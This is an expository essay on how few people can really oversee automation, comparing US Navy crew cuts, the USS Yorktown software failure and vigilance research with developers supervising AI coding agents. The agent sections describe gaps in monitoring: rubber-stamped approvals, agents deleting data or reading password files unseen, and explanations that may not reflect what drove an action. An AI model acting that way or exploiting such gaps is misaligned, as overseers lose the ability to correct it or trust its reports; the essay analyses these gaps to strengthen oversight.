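# When a Small Human Crew Can Still Oversee Automation: From Naval Ships to AI Agents

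## What it takes for a person to oversee a machine

In human oversight of automation, a machine does most of a task and a few people stay in charge to catch the failures it does not correct itself. Power plants, airliners and ships have run this way for decades. The US Navy relied on human oversight when it began to cut the crews of its existing ships in 2001, and software companies rely on it now when they let AI systems write code and run commands. In both settings, it is uncertain how few people are enough to catch a failure, and how much other work they can do at the same time.

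On a warship at sea, the sailor on duty at the controls of an automated engine plant reads voltages, pressures and temperatures, looks for unusual changes, and answers to an engineering officer. The duty normally lasts four hours, and under U.S. Navy standing regulations (2012) the sailor may not take on other work that would distract from it. A software developer supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, has no such protection. When the agent stops partway through a task to request permission to run a command, the developer must approve or refuse it while also wanting the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the obstacles to good oversight.

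### Real and nominal oversight

The sailor and the developer are both formally in charge, but either might still miss a failure. Oversight is real when people notice a failure, understand it, have the authority to act, and correct it before it does serious harm. It is nominal when people are formally in charge but would probably not catch or correct the machine's failures. The catch rate is the share of actual failures that an overseer stops or corrects.

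The difference matters because lawmakers often require human oversight as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) review the evidence on whether people can do this job and call it mixed. Operators have caught machine errors in some studies and accepted them in others. Some critics fear that an overseer who catches few errors only lends legitimacy to a flawed system.

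One way to sort the evidence is to treat real oversight as a chain of five steps.

1. Notice the failure. Someone has to see the drifting temperature, or the one harmful command among many harmless ones. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), and they check a machine less when it has usually been right (automation complacency).
2. Understand it. A low pressure reading may mean a leak or a broken gauge, and the two call for different responses.
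3. Have the authority to intervene. A Navy officer in charge of the bridge must decline a tactical order that would put the ship in immediate danger, and must tell the captain at once. An office worker who may press "reject", but whose rejections nobody considers, has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
4. Act in time. A developer who reads a command after it has run can no longer refuse it.
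5. Repair the damage. Closing a valve does not remove the water already in the hull, and stopping an agent does not bring back the files it deleted.

The chain is a convenient way to compare cases. No experiment has established that oversight has exactly these parts, and other writers divide it differently. Sterz and colleagues say the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The first two conditions largely overlap with the chain, while the other two concern the person's state of mind. An overseer lacks self-control in their sense if the job is so dull that any normal person's thoughts would wander, no matter how good the displays and the stop button are. An overseer who gains from approving everything may lack the right intentions. Either weakness can cause failures at several steps in the chain.

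### Why one weak step is enough

Suppose that each step succeeds 90 percent of the time once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

so the overseer deals fully with about 59 percent of failures and misses or mishandles the other 41 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, each step would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time.

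The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If an overseer notices only 30 percent of failures and performs the other four steps at 90 percent, the result is about 20 percent. Training that raises those four steps to 99 percent increases the result only to 29 percent, while raising noticing alone to 90 percent increases it to 59 percent. An organization whose overseers miss most failures would therefore gain more from helping them notice than from buying a better stop button.

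These figures are illustrations, and real steps are not independent. Taking longer to notice a problem leaves less time to act on it. Fatigue weakens several steps at once. A 2021 Defense Department study found that service members short of sleep were worse at staying vigilant, thinking through complex problems, communicating and deciding quickly. Multiplying five separately measured success rates can therefore mislead. If each step succeeds in 90 percent of all cases, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50 percent, if the failures never coincide, to 90 percent, if they always do.

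Dependence matters even more when an organization adds a second overseer. Two people who each catch 59 percent of failures would together catch 83 percent if their misses were unrelated. If both are tired or trust the same faulty display, the second person may add almost nothing.

### How a warship's crew is organized

Sailors on a warship stand watches, maintain the ship and fight damage, and mostly the same people do all three.

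A watch is a recurring period in which a sailor has specific duties at a station such as the helm, the lookout or the engine controls. At sea, the officer of the deck is in charge of the ship's safety, gives orders to the helm and the engines, and reports to the commanding officer. U.S. Navy regulations are especially detailed about handovers, because a crew copes less well with an emergency while one watch is replacing another. The relieving sailors normally arrive half an hour early, inspect the equipment, read the logs and discuss any odd readings. Two senior people in the same area never hand over at the same time. An officer who finds something seriously wrong should decline to take over until the captain or another authority gives guidance.

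Sailors maintain the equipment when they are off watch. Supervisors draw up a weekly schedule of planned maintenance and must report when their people cannot complete it. Each division also has a petty officer for damage control, the work of stopping fire and flooding and restoring damaged systems. The petty officer looks after the division's emergency gear and helps train the others.

The number of people on duty depends on the danger. In ordinary peacetime cruising, nobody mans the weapons, and the watch is only as large as safe operation requires. At general quarters, the highest state of readiness, the ship needs all hands to man every weapon, sensor, engineering station and damage control station, so even off-duty sailors are part of its emergency crew. If automation takes over the engine controls and the Navy cuts the sailor who stood watch there, the ship also loses a maintenance worker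 and a firefighter. The cut is safe only if someone has also reduced that other work or moved it elsewhere.

Some of the work moves ashore. Senior officers called type commanders are responsible for maintaining the ships of each fleet and training their crews, and crews refer repairs they cannot do themselves up the chain of command. A small crew therefore depends on people ashore, who cannot help in the first minutes of a fire.

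The manpower requirement is one of three numbers that can be mistaken for the size of a ship's crew. It is the number of sailors the Navy calculates the ship's workload needs. Analysts measure the work and compare it with the productive hours in a standard week. This estimate can be too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Navy Force Structure* (2017) that the standard week was out of date and that the Navy's rules did not require it to measure work in port. After the Navy updated these and other factors, the requirement for one class of destroyer rose by 32 sailors, about 10 percent.

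GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) compared the positions that ships' workloads required, the positions the Navy had funded, and the sailors actually aboard across the surface fleet. The Navy funded at most 94 percent of required enlisted positions in fiscal years 2017 to 2020, and it did not fill all of those. By September 2020, the average ship was 15 percent below its requirement. Until shortly before the report was published, the Navy tracked its crews against funded positions, which hid part of the gap. For example, a ship that needs 100 sailors, has money for 94 and has 85 aboard is 15 percent below its requirement but only about 10 percent below its funded positions.

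Even the count of sailors aboard can overstate how well a ship is crewed. GAO's April 2024 audit of crewing data, *Navy Readiness*, found that the rules let some junior sailors count as filling senior positions. Its September 2024 audit, also titled *Navy Readiness*, noted that some assigned sailors were unavailable, for instance because they were temporarily working on another ship. Oversight depends on the number of qualified people who are present, awake and free to respond, which is smaller than any of the three official counts.

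### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions with only limited or intermittent human supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to produce text. A user states a goal, and the model produces a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next command. This repeats until the task ends or a person stops it.

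Programmers have taken up agents quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 31 percent of respondents used them, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59 percent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how 203 users of coding agents said they supervise them. Sixty-three percent required approval or warnings before risky actions, 57 percent watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 56 percent inspected the code changes. Because the respondents volunteered and described their own habits, the survey is better evidence that all three practices are common than of their exact rates.

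Each oversight practice makes a different step difficult. A person who approves actions sees a permission prompt before the next action runs. Acting in time is easy, because refusing takes only a moment and the action has not run yet. Noticing and understanding a problem are harder, because the prompt may show a single command with little of the plan behind it.

Watching an agent run gives the overseer more context but requires steady attention. It works well for catching errors that develop over several steps. The developers in the survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent). Only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

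Reviewing finished work removes the time pressure, and a reviewer can reject bad code. But the agent has already acted by then, and it may have deleted data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code under review. Only 20 percent of the respondents kept or audited logs of their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

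The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also began overseeing the agent before it started, during configuration and planning. A limit set then, such as denying the agent access to a customer database, keeps working when nobody is paying attention.

### How ships and agents differ

The overseers in both cases are people, with the same limits on attention and the same need for sleep, but the machines differ more. A ship's engine controls follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, and the plant's pumps, pipes and shafts restrict what can happen. The plant's failures can still be confusing, but a crew can learn many of them in advance and rehearse the response. The Navy expects sailors on watch to frequently review the emergency procedures for their stations.

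Developers build agents to choose their own steps without detailed instructions, so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures beforehand. The overseer has no complete set of emergency procedures to rehearse and must judge whether an unfamiliar action makes sense for the goal. The overseer can't fully rely on the agent's written explanation, which may not reflect what drove the action. Agents also produce actions and text faster than people can properly review them.

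Software is also easy to copy. A second engine plant normally comes with a second ship and crew, while a developer can start more agents in minutes without hiring anyone. The number of agents one person can supervise at once, called the fan-out, then becomes a staffing decision, though often nobody makes it deliberately. Copies of one model may share a weakness, so a mistake the overseer misses once can recur in every copy.

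Some of these differences favor the developer. Pausing an agent is usually safe, unlike stopping a ship's engines in a crowded strait. An organization can run an agent in an isolated copy of its systems, where mistakes do no harm, and can often restore an earlier version of its code, although it cannot recall a leaked password. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

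## What experiments had shown about watching machines, 1948 to the 1990s

By 2001, when the US Navy began cutting its crews, psychologists had spent more than fifty years studying people who watch machines. Most of their experiments were about the early steps of oversight, noticing a failure and understanding it. Some also tested how well a person takes back control afterwards.

### The clock test

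During the Second World War, Royal Air Force observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book on how crews cope with sudden changes in workload. The Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job.

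Mackworth published the results in 1948. Each observer watched a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved around it one step per second, with a hundred steps to the full circle. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Observers caught roughly 85 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little under 75 percent in each half hour after that.

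Anyone paying attention could easily see a double jump, so poor eyesight or lack of skill cannot explain the drop. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in people watching for intrusions into computer networks, driving partly automated trains and monitoring industrial plants.

After two hours, Mackworth's observers were still catching nearly three of every four signals, so the drop was not the collapse that later writers sometimes describe. A Navy watch is twice as long, but a sailor who takes readings and talks to the rest of the watch has more to do than someone staring at a dial.

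### Bainbridge's argument

Mackworth's observers only had to press a key, but a person watching an automated plant must also take over when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined both tasks in process plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process can make the operator's problems worse instead of removing them.

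The argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable. This designer automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which may not form a sensible job. These tasks usually include watching the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skills that the automation keeps the operator from practicing. Experienced operators changing a plant's output by hand need only a few moves to bring it smoothly to the new level, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Operators who have spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like beginners again, and they will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which calls for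 more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too when people rarely use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Even a skilled operator may not know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, much as relieving sailors arrive early for a watch. An operator who has to act quickly when an alarm sounds has had no time to do this.

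Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. This is stronger than the clock test supports. It is still reasonable to conclude that monitoring should be left to an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

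Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argues that the response must be automatic and reliable. If that can't be achieved and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

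The paper draws on other people's studies rather than experiments of its own. No short laboratory study could check the paper's warning about later generations of operators, but the claim that people stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time was easier to test.

### The 1993 experiments on complacency

For a long time, few experiments tested how people detect a machine's failures. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of the early work, describes a 1967 study in which the experimenters altered the controls while people were tracking a target. The time people took to notice varied widely. Meanwhile, pilots and accident investigators spoke of complacency, and NASA's aviation incident reporting system had a category for it, but the term remained poorly defined.

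Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested the idea by giving 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Participants kept a target centered with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the automation normally turned on a red light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the out-of-range gauge and press a key.

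Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge malfunctions. For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 malfunctions per block (87.5 percent) for half of these people and 9 (56.25 percent) for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

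After the fourth block, the group with variable automation detected more than 80 percent of the automation's failures. The constant-automation group's detection rate stayed low, and the gap between the groups grew over the two hours. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but never caught up, although both groups had performed the task equally well when they practiced it by hand.

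Complacency depended on whether the automation's reliability changed. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The researchers had predicted this pattern because people tend to form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it.

A second experiment matters more for staffing. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reported on 40 participants in all, again found that detection was substantially worse after about 20 minutes when the automation's reliability was constant. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. The poor results therefore came from combining steady automation with other work, in this case a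 joystick task that needed constant correction and drew attention away from gauges that seemed to need little.

Session length may explain why people with a single task got worse in Mackworth's clock test but not in the 1993 experiments. Mackworth's observers declined after the first half hour, and the 1993 sessions lasted only 30 minutes. The results suggest giving overseers no competing work and relieving them often. The Navy has a rule against distracting work on watch, but developers who approve an agent's commands usually have other work to do and are not relieved often.

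### Taking back control

After noticing that a machine has failed, a person may also have to take over its job. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people perform a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do.

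People who still took part in decisions during normal operation understood the situation better than those who watched a fully automatic system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people process information more passively when they follow someone else's decisions than when they make their own. The experiment supports Bainbridge's argument that operators who only monitor a plant lack a current picture of it. It did not test her argument that they also lose skills through lack of practice, because a laboratory session is too short for that to happen.

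### Why rare failures are harder to catch

None of these experiments used failures that were truly rare. Mackworth's observers had 24 signals an hour, and Parasuraman's participants had to catch at least 12. A ship's control system or a coding agent may run for days without a serious failure. The finding that two failures per block were as hard to catch as seven is therefore weak evidence about how well people would catch one failure a month. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still limit performance with automation that was 99 percent reliable or better.

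How rare bad actions are should matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a person checks 1,000 of a machine's actions, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly suspects 5 percent of the good ones.

| | 100 bad actions | 1 bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught, on average | 80 | 0.8 |
| Good actions wrongly suspected | 45 | 50 |
| Share of suspicions that are correct | 64% | less than 2% |

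The person is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second, nearly every suspicion is a false alarm. A sensible person will learn to wait for stronger signs before stepping in, or to check less often, and will then miss more real failures. They will also have little chance to learn what a real failure looks like.

More reliable automation can still be safer overall, even if the person overseeing it catches a smaller share of failures. Suppose bad actions fall from 100 to 1 per 1,000, and the person's catch rate falls from 80 to 30 percent as a result. On average, 0.7 bad actions per 1,000 then get through, compared with 20 before. The danger is that an organization assumes its overseers still catch 80 percent and relies on them to stop the rare failures that would do the most harm.

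### Do trained operators do better?

Most participants in these experiments were doing an unfamiliar, tedious task for an hour or two with nothing at stake. People who know their plant, and whose lives may depend on it, could be far better at watching it. But the laboratory made watching easier in some ways, since failures came often and Parasuraman's participants had been told to expect them.

The radar observers who prompted Mackworth's research were trained and motivated, but they still missed submarines. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong or has missed something, and found that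 this bias affects teams as well as individuals.

In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but people did worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, whose group found this pattern, call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

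The benefit was clearer than the harm. On a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to resume the task by hand, though the second figure came from only nine studies. The trade-off looked much steeper in the six studies that compared automation that only analyzes information with automation that also selects an action. Choosing the action seems to help a great deal in keeping a person ready to take over. But the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so the objection about trained operators remained unresolved.

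Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation increased with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected decline in how well crews handled failures. In an exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so predictions from simple tasks may not apply to complex ones at all.

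Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve would not close, but the automated procedures that helped the crew kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The experiment also used few crews, and the operators' own ratings did point toward the predicted problem.

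The first of these criticisms is the most important for oversight. The nuclear study is good evidence that automation need not make a skilled crew worse at handling a broken valve, but it does not show whether the same crew would notice a wrong instruction from the automation. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the question open for complex workplaces. Findings for cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found a poor level of mental workload in drivers using partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

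### What reduces the effect

The best-supported remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of the effect, treats this as well established. An earlier experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues also found no lasting harm when people alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten of manual control. Bainbridge similarly suggested some hands-on control in every shift. Handing the task back requires that a person can still do it by hand at an acceptable speed and risk.

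Variable reliability produced better monitoring in 1993, but deliberately making automation less steady would be a strange remedy. Bainbridge advised against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. In one study Bainbridge cites, people with a computer aid did worse because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

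In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that show operators what the automation is doing. The displays appeared to help when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but the benefit did not reappear when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that the benefit extends to automation that works like an agent.

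## How the US Navy cut its crews and then reversed course, 1995–2012

Between 1995 and 2012, the US Navy reduced the number of sailors who watched over machinery, maintained it and fought fires, first on one cruiser and then on dozens of cruisers and destroyers. The consequences took years to appear, whereas the laboratory experiments on people watching machines had lasted a few hours at most.

### The case for smaller crews

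The main argument for smaller crews was that they would save money. The Navy's budget had fallen by 40 percent since 1985, but the cost of operating and supporting the fleet had hardly changed, which left less for new ships. In the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Optimized Surface Ship Manning* (2000), a panel of scientists, engineers and retired officers traced the problem largely to crews. Operation and support made up 70 percent of a ship's lifetime cost, and personnel made up 51 percent of that, or about 36 percent of the total.

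Advocates also thought smaller crews would be better for sailors. One of the committee's reasons for acting was concern about casualties, and a missile hit would put fewer people at risk on a ship with a smaller crew. The committee also hoped that better living conditions would help the Navy recruit and keep people at a time when more sailors had families and thought of home as being on shore. Eisman (1997), in *The New Navy Smarter Ships, Smaller Crews*, quoted Rear Admiral Daniel Murphy, a planner for the surface fleet, who wanted to "get the tedium out of the ship." Sensors and remote controls would do what sailors had done by walking around and looking.

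The committee defined the optimal crew for a ship with a given capability as the one that minimizes total lifetime cost, which is not necessarily the smallest crew. It plotted this cost against crew size. With very few sailors, the cost is high because expensive automation has to do their work. Adding sailors and removing equipment lowers the cost until the extra sailors cost more than the equipment they replace. The optimal crew is different for peacetime duties and for war. Because lifetime cost includes maintenance, any extra repairs that resulted from having fewer sailors would count against the smaller crew.

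The committee also said that a small crew would generally need more support from ashore. Its sailors would have to arrive better trained, since a small crew has less time to teach newcomers on the job. The committee warned that badly designed automation was dangerous. It also cited an experiment in which people who had been awake for 18 to 20 hours performed about as badly as people who were legally drunk. The British and Dutch navies had cut their frigate crews by 30 to 40 percent from the previous generation, partly by moving routine maintenance ashore, but the Royal Navy's shore organization took five years to adapt to its new frigate. The committee did not examine the US Navy's own shore support in any detail.

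The Navy's boldest plan was for the DD-21, a destroyer it was designing from scratch. Its 1997 requirements set a goal of 95 sailors and a limit of 150, compared with 365 on the existing Arleigh Burke class, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003). GAO calculated that a crew of 150 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, and more than $18 billion for a class of 32 ships. That is roughly $80,000 a year for each position removed.

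GAO favored the approach and criticized other shipbuilding programs for not setting such goals. The DD-21's designers were supposed to examine every task and assign it to people, software or equipment before setting the crew size. But the plan relied on technology that was not ready, including systems for damage control. The Navy restructured the program in November 2001 and relaxed the goal to 125 to 175 sailors. It applied similar thinking to the Littoral Combat Ship, a smaller vessel designed for a core crew of 40 to run the ship itself.

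### The Smart Ship trial

New designs would take years, so the Navy also tried to shrink the crew of a ship it already had. Admiral Jeremy Boorda, then head of the Navy, came up with the Smart Ship program, which began in 1995 on the cruiser USS Yorktown. The Navy installed about $8 million worth of sensors, computers and communications equipment. The new systems plotted the ship's course, adjusted the helm, controlled the engines, and helped the crew with damage control.

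The crew also reorganized its work. Three sailors stood an ordinary bridge watch instead of ten, and four stood watch in engineering instead of as many as thirteen. Other sailors joined "flex" teams that the watch could call on when a problem arose, or worked regular days on maintenance. The Naval Research Advisory Committee considered these procedures as important as the technology, and noted that some of them required no new equipment. A larger watch had both noticed problems and responded to them, but the smaller watch had to notice a problem and then call a flex team, which had to be rested and nearby.

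The largest cut was in damage control, which went from 124 assigned sailors to 64. Commander Eric Sweigard, the Yorktown's captain, defended the cut in the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships*, saying that most of those sailors had been sent to find out what the damage was and that sensors in every compartment could now locate it. Richard Rushton, the previous captain, said the number of firefighters had not fallen. John Shanahan, a retired vice admiral, objected that political priorities were forcing excessive cuts in people and maintenance.

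Sweigard's argument is reasonable for a fire that leaves the sensors and network working, but weaker for a missile hit that cuts the cables, because someone may again have to inspect the damage in person. The Navy tried out the smaller crew on a counter-narcotics patrol in the Caribbean, which could not show whether the argument holds after such a hit.

Rushton at first removed 56 enlisted sailors and 4 officers, and the Navy restored 12 of the enlisted positions before clearing the ship for permanent duty. The crew fell from 350 enlisted sailors and 26 officers to 306 and 22, a cut of about 13 percent, according to Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997). Other accounts put the cut at 10 to 15 percent. The Navy estimated savings of more than $2.8 million a year, enough to pay for the equipment in about three years.

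The work appeared to have shrunk too. Routine maintenance fell by 46 percent, and a Navy assessment team found that the remaining sailors had more free time. The sailors Eisman interviewed disagreed about the new arrangement. A signalman who was learning to navigate loved it. A boatswain's mate said that with so many shipmates gone, the others were chipping more paint and scrubbing more deck than ever. The boatswain's mate also expected the officers to bring back the old watches if the ship went into danger.

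Rushton thought the arrangement depended on training and said that without it "the whole thing falls like a house of cards." For every sailor who left, someone still aboard had to know enough of that person's job to do it when needed. The crew set up a training department, the first on a Navy ship. New arrivals learned basic damage control and qualified for watches in port within four weeks instead of about six months.

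### The Yorktown loses propulsion

On September 21, 1997, the Yorktown stopped off Cape Charles, Virginia. The trouble began when the control system failed to show that a fuel valve was closed, as Sweigard explained in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998). A petty officer tried to correct the reading by hand and entered a zero in a database. The software tried to divide by zero, and the database overflowed. The error spread through the network and crashed the control consoles and 27 remote terminals, and the ship lost control of its engines.

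Accounts differ about how serious the incident was. In Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), fleet officials said the ship had no propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes and did not need a tow. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who had serviced the Navy's automated control systems for 26 years, said it had to be towed to Norfolk and needed two days of repairs at the pier. But the passage from DiGiorgio's own article quoted in Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) mentions towing only in connection with earlier failures. Both captains denied a tow in September, and Rushton denied that the ship had ever been towed. The evidence for a tow in September is therefore weak, but the claim about earlier tows is harder to dismiss because Ron Redman, an official in the program office for this type of ship, also made it.

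A Navy memorandum called the failure the only loss of propulsion involving the control system since May 2, 1997, when the Navy stopped changing the software. Rushton acknowledged two earlier losses of propulsion during the trial, and said the crew had known the cause each time and quickly restored the systems. *Smart ship* (Rhea, 1998) reported that Rushton described two power losses of about 30 minutes each, probably the same two incidents.

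People disagreed most sharply about the cause. Navy officials blamed human error. DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT, the Microsoft operating system on the ship's computers, and Redman said it had caused other shutdowns aboard. Microsoft, Rushton and Canadian Aviation Electronics (CAE), which made the control software, all said Windows was not responsible. The official leading the Navy's inquiry said early on that the failure looked like "a basic programming problem."

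"Human error" is a poor explanation of why the cruiser stopped, because the petty officer entered the zero in response to a false reading and the software should have rejected it. CAE said in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) that later versions would have prevented the crash. Rushton said that the Navy had deliberately left out the usual safeguards until the installation was complete. CAE had finished the job in eight months instead of the usual three years or so, and the ship went to sea without the formal testing and certification that CAE's products normally received.

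These accounts don't show that the crew cuts caused the failure or that a larger crew would have recovered faster. It was obvious that the ship had stopped, but the fault was harder to understand and repair. CAE said it supplied a workaround within two hours of the ship's request for help. Afterwards the crew knew that changing the zero to any other number would restore everything. The automation also made the failure larger, because one bad entry in a shared database could disable controls all over the ship. A smaller crew in that position needs either a manual alternative or expert help that arrives in time.

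The Navy's evaluation of the trial did not take the failure into account. Two days before it happened, the Atlantic surface fleet had sent the head of the Navy an assessment that the Yorktown met all its mission requirements. The final report, which the fleet's commander approved on October 17, did not mention the crash.

The Navy went ahead with plans to install similar equipment on the other 26 cruisers of the class. Walsh reported in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* that the first installation took 70 weeks instead of nine. The Navy and its contractor agreed to end most of the program after a handful of ships, so the automation that had made a smaller crew possible on the Yorktown spread much more slowly than planned.

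### Optimal manning

In October 2001, the Navy began optimal manning, a program to run existing ships with smaller crews. *Military Readiness* (GAO, 2010) describes the pilot projects that started the program, on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius. Analysts studied the sailors' jobs to check that fewer people could do them without reducing the ships' capabilities. In March 2004, the Navy applied the results to its other cruisers and destroyers.

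Much of the reduction came from the watches. Under typical conditions at sea, the Navy no longer posted port and starboard lookouts, the sailors who scan the water on either side of the ship. It also combined stations so that one watchstander (a sailor on duty at a station) did work that several had done before. A task analysis can show whether one person has time for all of these tasks, but not how often that person would notice a rare failure while busy with the rest, which people did poorly in the 1993 complacency experiments.

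When the Navy set a ship's manpower requirement, it counted only the work that crews did at sea, because it had long assumed, without testing it, that they had less to do in port. Senior people on all 11 ships that GAO visited said that work in port was increasing. Stricter antiterrorism rules required more armed guards there, along with the training to qualify them. Fewer sailors were available to do the work, because they usually took leave and attended courses while in port, and the Navy sometimes sent them to help other ships.

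The average numbers of enlisted sailors, taken from GAO's figures, changed as follows.

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers: required | 383 | 308 | 301 |
| Cruisers: funded | 345 | 308 | 295 |
| Cruisers: assigned | 342 | 347 | 291 |
| Destroyers: required | 324 | 290 | 259 |
| Destroyers: funded | 292 | 285 | 251 |
| Destroyers: assigned | 290 | 307 | 240 |

Crew requirements fell by 21 percent on cruisers and 20 percent on destroyers over the eight years, but the crews themselves shrank later. A Navy official told GAO that after cutting positions, the Navy waited for the sailors in them to rotate to their next assignments and then did not replace them. In 2004, when the Navy extended optimal manning to the fleet, the average cruiser still had 39 more enlisted sailors than its new requirement, and destroyers had more enlisted sailors than in 2001. Any harm from smaller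 crews would therefore have appeared mostly in the second half of the decade.

### How new assumptions shrink a crew on paper

Part of the fall in crew requirements came from a change in how the Navy calculated them. To turn a ship's workload into a number of sailors, the Navy adds allowances to the basic hours of work and divides the total by the hours a sailor has available each week. One allowance, the productivity allowance, covers delays from fatigue, personal needs, the environment and unavoidable interruptions. In February 2002, the Navy raised the standard workweek from 67 to 70 hours and cut the productivity allowance from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent.

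Suppose a ship has 5,000 hours of basic productive work a week, such as maintenance. The number of sailors needed is

5,000 × (1 + allowance) ÷ workweek.

| | Old standards | New, 8% allowance | New, 2% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours including allowance | 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,100 |
| Hours in the standard workweek | 67 | 70 | 70 |
| Sailors needed | 90 | 77 | 73 |

The requirement falls by 14 to 19 percent even though no tasks have been removed and no machines installed. The longer week alone would save only about four sailors, so most of the reduction comes from assuming fewer delays. The effect on a whole crew would be smaller because some stations must be manned around the clock. Each of these takes 168 hours a week regardless of interruptions, so the productivity allowance doesn't affect it.

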